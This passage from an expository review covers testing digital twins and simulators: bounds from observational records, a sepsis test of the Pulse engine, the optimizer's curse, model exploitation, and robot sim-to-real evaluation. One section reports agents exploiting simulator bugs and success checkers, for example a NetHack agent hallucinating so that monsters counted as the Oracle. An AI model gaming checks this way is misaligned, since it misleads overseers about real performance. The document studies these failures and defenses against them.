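A randomized trial removes the problem because it assigns actions at random, so no hidden reason can link the action to the outcome. If the hospital in the earlier example had picked its 60 patients at random, the other 40 would differ from them only by chance, and the drug would cure about 70% of all patients. Records are also enough if staff chose each action using only recorded information, perhaps with some random variation, but Cornish and colleagues consider that an unsafe assumption for most real data.

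They allow another exception for deterministic systems, in which the recorded state and the action together fix what happens next, so no hidden factor can influence the outcome. It may be reasonable to assume this in some low-level physics and engineering. But the car's records were misleading because they left out part of its state, even though stopping distance looks like plain mechanics.

These exceptions do not cover actions that nobody has taken. A trial of two doses does not show what a third dose would do, unless someone adds an assumption about how the effect changes with the dose.

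### Finding predictions that must be wrong

Records cannot certify a twin, so Cornish and colleagues use them to look for predictions that must be wrong whatever the hidden reasons were. They credit the idea to Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. Their calculation extends a result the economist Charles Manski published in 1990.

Take an outcome Y that always lies between 0 and 1. It could be 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies. Let p be the share of people who received action a, and m their average outcome. Let u be the average that the other people would have had under a, which nobody knows. If everyone received a, the average would be

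E[Y(a)] = p·m + (1 − p)·u

The records supply p and m. All that anyone knows about u is that it lies between 0 and 1, and putting in those two extremes gives

p·m ≤ E[Y(a)] ≤ p·m + (1 − p)

The distance between the bounds is 1 − p, the share of people who did not receive the action.

If 80% of people received the action and averaged 0.6, the lower bound is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the upper bound is 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68. A twin that predicts 0.75 is therefore wrong by at least 0.07. For 0.75 to be right, the remaining 20% would have to average 1.35 on a scale that ends at 1.

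A twin that predicts 0.58 is in the middle of the same bounds, so, sampling error aside, it is off by at most 0.10. By Theorem 3, the records can't show that this twin is exactly right, but a planner who can tolerate an error of 0.10 in the average doesn't need it to be. Records can therefore support a claim that a twin is accurate enough when nearly everyone received the action in question.

If only 10% received the action and their outcomes again averaged 0.6, the bounds are 0.06 and 0.96. The records would refute a prediction of 0.98, but they are compatible with both 0.1 and 0.9. For an action that nobody has tried, p is 0 and the bounds are 0 and 1, so records alone can refute almost nothing. Users face this problem when an AI system proposes something new, such as the surgical waiting-list rule in the first section, which no clinic had used. A hospital could use its records to check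 parts of the simulator in that example, such as how often patients cancel, but it would have to assume that patients would cancel at the same rate under the new rule.

Deciding which of two actions is better is harder still. In the case where 80% received the action, if the other 20% all received an alternative and averaged 0.5, the bounds for the alternative are 0.10 and 0.90. The advantage of the first action could then be anything from 0.48 − 0.90 = −0.42 to 0.68 − 0.10 = 0.58. This range always includes zero, whatever the numbers. So without further assumptions, records cannot establish which action is better on average, though they can rule out some claims about how much better it is.

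In plans with several steps, p quickly becomes small. If half of the patients still on a plan leave it each hour, only one in 16 completes four hours, and the bounds are about 0.94 apart. Cornish and colleagues derived bounds for subgroups defined by how patients' readings develop. A patient who leaves the plan counts towards a subgroup if their readings fitted it until then. For example, most doctors may give the same drugs every hour to patients whose blood pressure stays low, which would make p high and the bounds close together for that subgroup. Cornish and colleagues also proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without adding assumptions.

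### The test on sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body for medical training and research. Earlier assessments had compared its output with values from the medical literature and the opinions of experts. The new test used hourly readings from the first four hours in intensive care of 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each hour, staff could choose among five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of drugs that raise blood pressure, which made 25 possible actions.

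The team used 583 of the patients to decide what to test and kept the other 11,094 for testing. A typical test concerned the average of one reading, such as blood sodium, after a particular sequence of doses, in patients of one sex and age group whose readings had been high or low during that sequence. The team chose 721 such combinations and tested a lower and an upper bound for each, for a total of 1,442 hypotheses. Blood readings have no natural limits, so the team capped each one at the 20th and 80th percentiles of its values among the 583 patients. They generated 26,115 simulated patient histories with Pulse. They counted a failure only when Pulse's average was outside a bound by more than sampling error could explain, and they corrected for the number of tests so that the chance of any false alarm was at most 5%.

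Pulse failed 85 of the 1,442 tests, or about 6%. The paper's text gives ten physiological quantities with at least one failure, but its tables list nine: blood chloride (24 failures), sodium (21), potassium (13), skin temperature (10), calcium (5), glucose (5), arterial carbon dioxide (3), bicarbonate (2) and systolic blood pressure (2). Pulse's averages were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose, which is useful information for its developers. Manski's original bounds, which ignore how patients' readings change over time, produced only 22 failures in 690 tests.

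Many of the 85 failures may come from Pulse's starting values rather than from its model of how the body responds to treatment. The version in the study lets users set a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate at the start, and gives every other quantity a default value. All but two of the failures concern quantities that started from defaults. A very sick patient's blood sodium over the next four hours, for example, depends heavily on its starting level.

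The other 1,357 results cannot be counted as passes, because a test can also find no failure when its bounds are too far apart to expose the simulator's errors. This could be why Pulse had no failures in 162 tests of heart rate.

The team also plotted the comparison most people would make: Pulse's average against the recorded average for patients who received the same treatment. Of the two patient groups they plotted for bicarbonate, Pulse failed the test in the first hour in the group where the averages were closer together, but did not fail at any hour in the group where they were further apart. For glucose, they compared recorded and simulated values in two other groups. The plots looked almost the same, but Pulse failed in only one of the groups.

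For example, suppose 30% of one group received a treatment and averaged 0.6. The bounds are 0.18 and 0.88, so a twin that predicts 0.75 passes. In another group, 90% received the treatment and also averaged 0.6. The bounds are now 0.54 and 0.64, so a twin that predicts 0.67 fails, even though its prediction is closer to the recorded average than the first twin's.

That second twin's error might be as small as 0.03, which may not matter. No practical simulator is likely to be exactly interventionally correct, and with enough data even a trivial error can make it fail. A doctor would want to know how far outside the bounds Pulse's sodium levels were, and whether an error of that size would change any treatment.

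Cornish and colleagues also assume that the real system behaves the same way when people use the twin as it did when they tested it. A change between testing and use is called distribution shift. The MIMIC-III patients were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012, so a twin that passed every test on them could still be wrong about today's patients. The team describe their choice of subgroups as ad hoc, and tests on groups based on sex, age and one reading might miss an error that affects only patients with kidney failure, for example. The team suggest that machine learning could help find the groups in which a twin fails. Analysts can also get tighter bounds by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden reasons influenced the staff, but the results then depend on that assumption being true.

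### Claims that an intervention could refute

Observing what happens after a deliberate change is a much stronger test than any of these calculations. In a *Nature Physics* comment, *A digital twin should make a risky claim*, De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the term "digital twin" for models that people can update, test against intervention and show to fail. The National Academies' definition requires updating and prediction, but not such a test.

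For the surgical waiting list, a risky claim would be a forecast written down before anyone uses the new rule, such as that average waits will be at least ten weeks shorter in clinics that adopt the rule than in clinics that don't. If the hospital includes enough clinics and chooses by lot which ones adopt the rule, nobody can blame a poor result on hidden differences between them.

Few organizations can run a trial for every decision, but a collection of trials can show how far to trust records in similar cases. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used trials this way for job training in the United States. Using program records on 105,216 participants and tax records on 327 million adults, they trained a machine-learning model to predict what each participant would have earned without the program, then compared the prediction with the participant's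 actual earnings. They expected unrecorded factors such as motivation to bias the results, so they used 37 randomized trials to measure how large the bias tends to be. The estimates from records closely matched the trial results, with typical errors about as large as the trials' own.

That is strong evidence that rich records can sometimes replace an experiment, although Raj Chetty also leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programs. The "twins" in this study are predictions of what people would have earned without training, and most people in the tax records did not receive the training. There would be no such data for a twin of a program that nobody had tried.

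Records have proved less reliable elsewhere. Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024) used 44 randomized trials of development programs to estimate the typical bias of studies without randomization. After allowing for that bias, they found that even an infinitely large nonrandomized study could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, and many worthwhile programs have smaller effects. A hospital would need trials of its own, or from similar hospitals, to learn which of these cases its records resemble.

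Even a small trial can help correct estimates made from a large set of records. In *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator*, Chetty, Athey and Imbens (2025) propose a method for cases where the experiment measures only some of the outcomes in the records. A hospital might randomize a scheduling rule for three months, measure its effect on waiting times, and compare the result with the estimate from its records. It could then use the difference to correct the records-based estimate of the rule's effect on survival, which takes years to observe. The correction would work only if the hidden factors that bias the waiting-time estimate bias the survival estimate in a related way.

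## What happens when an AI searches a flawed simulator for the best action

The tests described so far check a simulator on actions that have already been chosen. An AI system that proposes actions may instead try thousands of them in the simulator and recommend the one with the highest score. That score may be high because the action is good or because the simulator overestimates the action. The more actions the system tries, the larger the error in the highest score is likely to be. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore be badly wrong about the action the system recommends.

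### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a simulator to compare new schedules that are all exactly as good as the present one, so each has a true gain of 0. The simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The simulated gain of any one schedule is then 0 on average, but the highest simulated gain averages about 1.5 among 10 schedules, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000. A hospital that adopts the top-scoring schedule of the 1,000 would therefore expect a gain of about 3.2, although the true gain is 0.

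Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an action's estimated value and μ its true value. Call the action with the highest estimate the winner, and the action with the highest true value the best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best action's estimate, and its true value is no higher, so

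V(winner) − μ(winner) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The winner's estimate is therefore too high on average, or at best correct.

The disappointment is smaller when the actions' true values are further apart. With three actions whose true values are one standard deviation apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. They had originally printed average disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in their simulation. Errors that affect every action alike also cause less disappointment. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all the actions, the expected disappointment halves.

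The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the choice a bad one. If the simulator is equally reliable about every action, the one with the highest score is still the best choice. The choice gets worse when the simulator is less reliable about some actions than others. Suppose the hospital knows from experience that its present schedule is worth 1. Ten untried schedules are each worth 0, but the simulator's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. There is an 82% chance that at least one untried schedule will look better than the present one. With 100 untried schedules, it is practically certain.

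Rare, large errors are especially dangerous when the search is extensive. Suppose a bug adds 20 points to the score of one action in a thousand in an otherwise perfect simulator. The average error is only 0.02 points. A person who tries ten actions has a 1% chance of trying an affected one, but a system that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. The system will then recommend an affected action unless some other action is better by more than 20 points. Repeating each run with new random numbers doesn't help, because the bug is there every time.

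Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. If true values center on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the adjustment multiplies each score by 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. A score of 3.2 then becomes a forecast of about 0.6. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may have no good source for these probabilities. A hospital could estimate them from earlier schedules that it had both simulated and used, but it would need quite a few that resembled the new ones.

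### How errors add up over a plan

Most plans involve a series of actions, and an error at one step can affect all the later ones. In reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns by trial and error, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A 2002 result called the simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the error in a simulator's estimate of a policy's value.

Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let a reward t steps ahead count for γᵗ of its face value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The most that any policy can earn is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Let ε be the simulator's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, over all states and actions. (Formally it is the total variation distance, the most by which the simulated and real probabilities of any set of next states can differ.) If the simulator has the rewards right, then

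|simulated value − real value| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a wrong step can lose all the later rewards, and the other because the simulator can be wrong at every step. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step allows a value error of 9.9 out of 100. An error of 0.01 per step allows 99 out of 100, which makes the bound almost useless for judging the policy.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that the standard formula gives too large a bound because it counts the same misplaced probability more than once. The paper's replacement is the smallest bound that holds in every case. It is about 9 out of 100 for an error of 0.001 and about 50 out of 100 for an error of 0.01.

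Small simulator errors are most serious when the system cannot recover from their consequences. Suppose a ward earns 1 point for every day it is open, and the simulator leaves out a 1% chance each day that the ward closes for good. The simulated value is 100, but the real value is about 50. If the ward instead reopened the morning after a closure, the simulator's error per step would still be 0.01, but the real value would be about 99.

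Lobel and Parr point out that the loss from choosing a policy in the simulator can be twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the policy it ranks first and underestimate the one that is actually best. For an error of 0.01, twice the bound is 99.5 out of 100, so even the improved formula guarantees almost nothing.

These bounds use the largest error for any state and action, while most tests measure the average error on typical data. Accuracy one step ahead also doesn't ensure accuracy later. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a learned simulator of a four-legged robot and trained it in two ways. The first version learned to predict the next step from recorded data, and the second learned from longer runs of its own predictions. The first was slightly more accurate one step ahead in short tests, but after 368 steps its error was about six times that of the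 second. The second version was also better on all ten recordings when tested on data left out of its training.

### When exploitation is unavoidable

Model exploitation means preferring an action because a simulator's error makes it look best, when another would work better in the real system. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy A is better than some policy B in reality but worse in the simulator. A simulator can have small errors everywhere and still rank two policies in the wrong order, or have large errors and rank every pair correctly.

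Exploitation is provably essentially unavoidable when the set of available policies includes some policy and every slight adjustment to its probabilities of choosing each action. For any policy, some direction of adjustment improves the result fastest. If that direction differs between the simulator and the real system, some small adjustment improves the simulated result and worsens the real one, so the simulator ranks the original and adjusted policies in the wrong order. The only way to avoid this is for the two directions to agree everywhere, and then the simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does. The theorem excludes simulators in which every policy scores the same.

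The theorem assumes that the system has finitely many states and actions, which is false of most robots and of any hospital model that treats time as continuous. This assumption probably matters less than the definition of "exploitable", which counts every ranking reversal, however small. A simulator is exploitable even if it only misranks two schedules whose average waits differ by a minute, a difference too small to matter to a manager. The theorem doesn't show that a search will find a reversed pair, or that the policy with the highest simulated score is a bad one. It also holds for policies close to the best, but if "close" means within a minute of the best real average wait, choosing the wrong one adds at most a minute. The theorem rules out an imperfect simulator that always ranks policies correctly, but it doesn't establish how much harm a simulator's mistakes will do.

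The theorem doesn't apply to a hospital that compares ten fixed schedules, because the set of policies is finite. For finite sets, exploiting a simulator differs from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score because the scoring rule fails to capture what its designers wanted. Almost any finite set of policies has an imperfect scoring rule that never reverses their true order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for imperfect simulators. Their counterexample is rather harmless, since it consists of three policies that every possible simulator ranks correctly. A short list of schedules may therefore be safe, but nobody has found a general condition for telling when it is.

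They also work out how far ahead people can plan if small reversals don't matter. Let τ be the tolerance, so that a reversal counts only if the two policies differ by more than τ in reality and by more than τ the other way in the simulator. There are no such reversals as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/ε)] / 2

With a tolerance τ of 1, the safe horizon is about 33 steps if the error per step ε is 0.001, and 11 steps if it is 0.01. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(τ/ε). Under this rule, planning twice as far ahead requires cutting the error per step to a quarter.

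The formula gives a worst case, and actual reversals can be much smaller. The paper compares the two for four small simulators with a horizon of 10, where no policy can earn more than 10. The upper limits from the formula ranged from 5.6 to 8.8, but the largest actual reversals were 0, 0, 0.66 and 4.35. The simulator with the largest error per step, 0.81, had a largest reversal of 0.66, while one with an error of 0.64 had a largest reversal of 4.35. Error per step is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a simulator is, and it is hard to measure for actions that nobody has tried.

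### Bugs and blind spots that agents have found

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers. In one, OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't on the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.

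Another group trained agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The scores rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the games. The agents had learned to move their units out of the area where they controlled them, so that the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and fought for them.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In the real game, monsters throw fireballs at the player. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and made fireballs disappear as they formed. It could also read the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a strategy usually fails in the real game because it leads to situations unlike the training data, where the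 learned simulator is wrong.

A stronger search can find flaws that a weaker one missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. An agent trained with help from a language model learned to stay on the first level and eat a mold that causes hallucinations, so that nearby monsters sometimes looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted these monsters as the Oracle, so the agent's recorded success rate was 40%, which was unprecedented. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, so their failure to exploit the program was poor evidence that it was sound.

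Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often exploitation happens. It doesn't happen every time. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual scores for an agent that learned to swing up a two-part pendulum. The paper attributes this to the agent looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gave errors little time to build up. A hospital gets some of the same protection if it revises its surgical schedule every morning, but not when it decides on an irreversible operation.

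### Penalizing disagreement

According to *RENEW* (2026), a search in practice exploits a learned simulator's errors mainly where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. The paper proposes using people's preferences between outcomes to repair these regions, and tests the idea on small mazes. A popular way to find the uncertain regions is to train several simulators, called an ensemble, on the same data and see where they disagree. The search then maximizes r − λu, where r is the simulated reward, u is the amount of disagreement, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

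*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests this on a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher reward in the learned simulator but visited more states where the ensemble disagreed. Larger penalties lowered that reward and narrowed the gap between it and the reward the policy earned in a separate physics simulator. Some of the lost reward existed only in the learned simulator, but a large penalty can also rule out good actions that are unfamiliar.

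Singh tested whether disagreement measures error correctly, using the published version of a five-member ensemble for a similar robot. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but it greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than the spread among members, compared with the roughly 68% expected if that spread were a proper standard deviation.

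One cause was that the program started each member's next step from the average of all five predictions, so the members could not drift apart as errors accumulated. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose from 4.6% to 33%. The members also shared most of their neural network, so a mistake in the shared part would appear in all five. The study used one robot and ten 20-second recordings, and Singh did not train a policy, so it doesn't show how much damage a misjudged penalty would do. It suggests that engineers should use disagreement between members to decide which predictions to check first, not as a margin of error.

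Ensembles also miss any error that comes from the data. In the car records from the previous section, only drivers with new brake pads braked hard. Five simulators trained on those records would all predict a stopping distance of 40 meters, which is wrong for the fleet.

### Staying close to the data

A stricter defense is to keep the search within the region the data cover. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops a simulated run when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, which suggests that the run has left that region, or when small uncertainties have added up to too much over many steps. The agent learns only from the part of each run before the stop.

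This approach worked well on a small unicycle robot that is hard to keep upright. After 11 minutes of data from the real robot, the agent substantially outperformed a conventional controller at racing. A related method trained a filter to block actions that would lead to failure or into uncertain regions. It had about 100 times fewer failures during learning than methods that only limit the expected number of failures. The team says the filter gives no rigorous guarantee. The approach also relies on disagreement being a good sign of error. Singh's results support using disagreement for ranking, but not for setting a threshold in real units.

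The drawback is that the search can recommend only actions the data already cover. The robot could go back to the real floor and collect more data to enlarge the region it could safely explore. Hospitals can't experiment so freely. A strict limit would have prevented the waiting-list agent in the first section from recommending its rule, because no clinic had ever used one like it. That might be the right result if nobody can check the simulator's predictions for such a rule, but it would also remove much of the reason for using AI to look for new rules.

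### A second simulator kept out of the search

Researchers can also check the winning action in a simulator that the search never used. For example, the best of 1,000 worthless actions appears to be worth 3.2. A second simulator with independent errors will score that action at 0 on average, exposing the mistake. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second will still score it at about 2.6 on average. A second simulator built by the same team, or written by the same language model, may share many of the first one's errors and therefore offer little protection.

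The hospital also has to keep the second simulator out of the search. If the AI system submits its ten best candidates and the hospital picks the one that scores highest in the second simulator, the optimizer's curse applies again. Even with independent errors, the highest-scoring of ten worthless actions will appear to be worth about 1.5. And if the AI system can see the second simulator's scores and try again, it will soon be optimizing for those scores too.

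The research closest to this idea uses many variants of one simulator. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "simulation optimization bias" for a policy's tendency to look better in the simulators it was trained in than it really is. The paper varies physical quantities such as mass and friction, and measures how well a policy carries over from one set of variants to another. Two experiments that moved policies from simulation to real machines supported the method. But variants of one simulator share the same equations. If all of them let ramps pass through walls, a policy that relies on this flaw will succeed in every one. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) also uses results from the real machine to adjust the range of variants.

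An independently built simulator would be a better check, but it costs nearly as much as the first. If the two disagree, the hospital learns only that at least one is wrong. It would then have to find out why, and people in a hurry may instead believe the more favorable result.

### Training the simulator against its exploiter

The defenses above leave the simulator as it is and restrict or check the search. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to change how developers train the simulator. Developers usually minimize the average error of its predictions, which can waste effort on details that don't matter. For example, a simulator of a room with a television might spend much of its capacity on predicting the picture, even though the robot in the room only needs to avoid the furniture. Dann and colleagues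 instead want the simulator M̂ that solves

min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π in reality) − V(π in M̂)|

One player looks for the policy π whose value V the simulator estimates with the largest error, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error.

Searching all policies for the worst one takes too much computation, so the practical version trains a neural network, called a critic, to tell real next steps from simulated ones. The critic's judgments show where the simulator is wrong. A second agent is rewarded for reaching those places in the real system. The developers add its experience to the training data, retrain the simulator and repeat. Dann and colleagues prove that, for reasonably smooth systems, the maximum reward this agent could get limits how badly the simulator can misjudge any policy.

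The first test of the method used five simulated machines, with training data that contained few examples from difficult regions, such as the moment a foot hits the ground. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced errors in those regions by a factor of between 1.55 and 2.20. It also reduced the average error on four of the machines. On the fifth, a pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, so choosing a simulator by average accuracy would have meant choosing the more exploitable one. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the new method collected extra data from the difficult regions, while ordinary training used only the original data.

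The second test was fairer because both methods got a million steps in the real environment. The ordinary method used them to collect high rewards, and the new one used them to find the simulator's errors. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator. On four control tasks, the policies from the new method's simulators came close to the best possible real performance, while those from the ordinary method's simulators failed on three.

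This is the strongest experimental result for any of the four defenses, but the "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, where a million steps are easy to run and a crash harms nobody. The mathematical guarantee also requires data covering the states that an exploiting policy would visit. In a hospital, collecting that data would mean deliberately trying treatments or schedules for which the simulator's predictions are probably wrong. Developers could more safely use the method to train a fast learned simulator against a slow, detailed one. The fast simulator would then be harder to exploit where it differs from the detailed one, but it would repeat any mistake the detailed one makes about patients.

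## Paired trials in simulation and reality: robots and vehicles

Robot developers can test a simulator more directly than most hospitals can. They run the same policy in the simulator and on the real machine, from matching starting positions, and compare the results. Because they choose what to test, their results aren't distorted by hidden reasons for the choices, as hospital records are. They can also repeat a trial many times, since a robot that drops a cup harms nobody.

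Most of the policies in these studies are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", into movements of a robot arm. Developers keep producing new versions and need to know which is best. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work, so a reliable simulator would save a lot of time.

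### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance in the real system. One source is contact physics. A simulator can predict a robot arm's path to within a millimeter and still be wrong about whether a cup slips out of the gripper, because that depends on friction. Another source is sensing. A policy trained on real camera images may not recognize a simulated can if its color or lighting is slightly wrong.

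Delays matter most for fast machines. If a camera image takes a tenth of a second to reach the policy, a car traveling at 15 meters per second moves 1.5 meters in that time. A simulator that delivers images instantly will make the car look safer than it is. People on the road also react to vehicles. If a simulated car brakes earlier than the real car did in a recording, the driver behind would have reacted differently, so the simulator has to generate a reaction that the recording doesn't contain.

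Chance adds to the disagreement between simulated and real trials. A real robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same starting position, so even a perfect simulator would not match every trial. Developers therefore compare success rates over many trials.

### Success rates and rankings

As with the schedules in the first section, a simulator can rank policies correctly even if its predicted success rates are wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 30% of real trials. Simulator A predicts 40%, 35% and 15%, which are half the real rates but in the right order. Simulator B predicts 70%, 75% and 30%, which are much closer to the real rates but rank the second-best policy first. A developer who wants to keep the best version should use A, while a factory that needs a success rate of at least 60% should use B.

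Most studies report the Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means they follow a rising line exactly. Simulator A scores 1, although all its success rates are wrong, and B scores 0.96. The correlation also depends heavily on which policies the developers include. Without the third policy, B's correlation drops to −1.

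To deal with this, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy i, it finds the policies j that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of i, and takes the largest real difference among them. It then averages these differences over all n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator ranks i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

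Here R is the real success rate. Simulator A scores 0, the best possible result. B reverses the order of two policies that are 10 points apart, so it scores (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Reversing the best and worst policies would raise its score far more. Like the correlation, MMRV does not penalize errors in the success rates that leave the order unchanged.

### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues tested these measures on SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that run on a conventional physics engine. They put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, then replayed recorded actions and adjusted the simulated motors until the arm moved as the real one had. They wanted to show developers which policies were better, not to reproduce real success rates exactly.

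The study covered about 1,500 episodes on two kinds of robot. One set of tests compared six policies at picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.92, and the MMRV averaged 0.056. A common shortcut, which measures how well a policy predicts the actions in recorded human demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.31 with real success rates.

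SIMPLER also predicted which of two policies would be more sensitive to the robot arm's appearance. In simulation, the first policy never succeeded until the team corrected the arm's colors, after which it succeeded 29% of the time. The second policy was less affected by the arm's appearance. When the team then wrapped a real arm in gift paper, the first policy's performance again fell more than the second's.

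These results have not carried over to every later policy. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy that did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink but had a high success rate on the real robot. A simulator that works well for six policies can therefore give badly wrong results for a seventh, which matters if an AI system keeps proposing new ones.

### Simulators made from generated video

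Building scenes by hand is slow, and physics engines handle cloth and liquids poorly, so developers have turned to world models, which are learned simulators that generate video. The policy receives an image and chooses a movement. The world model then generates the images that should follow, and the policy uses them to choose its next movement.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to evaluate robot policies (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second generated video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

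The team also edited the starting images to change the background, add soft toys as distractions, or replace the object with an unfamiliar one, and then recreated the edited scenes physically. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce performance the most and a distraction the least. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The project used more than 1,600 real trials in all.

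Some edited scenes were dangerous. When told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, the simulated robot closed the laptop on the scissors. When told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. The simulator also made physical mistakes. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

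Several 2026 studies report even closer agreement. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a learned simulator with RoboArena, a ranking based on real trials at several institutions. They ran eight policies in the simulator from the starting images of the real trials, generating 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each. An AI model scored each video from 0 to 5, and these scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's. The evaluation took about 100 hours on a single high-end chip.

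Objects sometimes disappear in these videos, so Jeon and colleagues told the AI judge to credit a policy for its progress before the error. This is fairer to the policy, but the high correlation then depends on the scoring method as well as the simulator. A user who counted only successes might get a different ranking.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 real sessions. The simulator received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, which made the test easier than judging a new policy without that information. If a real robot missed a cup and reached for it again, the sequence would include the second reach, revealing that the first had failed.

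A conventional physics engine can do about as well when the scenes look realistic. *POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, turns a short video of a room into a three-dimensional scene and uses a physics engine to simulate contacts. The team ran 600 real trials and more than 93,000 simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.98 when measured against RoboArena's scores, but averaged 0.83 in the team's own paired trials. They also found that the openly available video models struggled with physical interaction. One drawback of their method is that the policies need a little extra training on simulated demonstrations, so the policy in the simulator is not quite the one on the real robot.

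Many of these comparisons use few real trials. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 on tasks with a lot of physical contact, based on 20 real trials per policy. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example in which two policies differ by 18 points after 20 trials each, yet the lower-scoring policy still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one. Some apparent errors in a simulator's ranking may therefore be due to errors in the ranking from real trials.

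### Where the videos go wrong

The high correlations come mostly from scores averaged over many tasks, where a simulator's mistakes can cancel out. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared policies within each task and found much weaker agreement. It tested seven world models on 20 two-armed tasks, with 50 trials of each of five policies per task. The reference was a conventional physics simulator, so the results show how well the world models imitate that simulator, not the real world.

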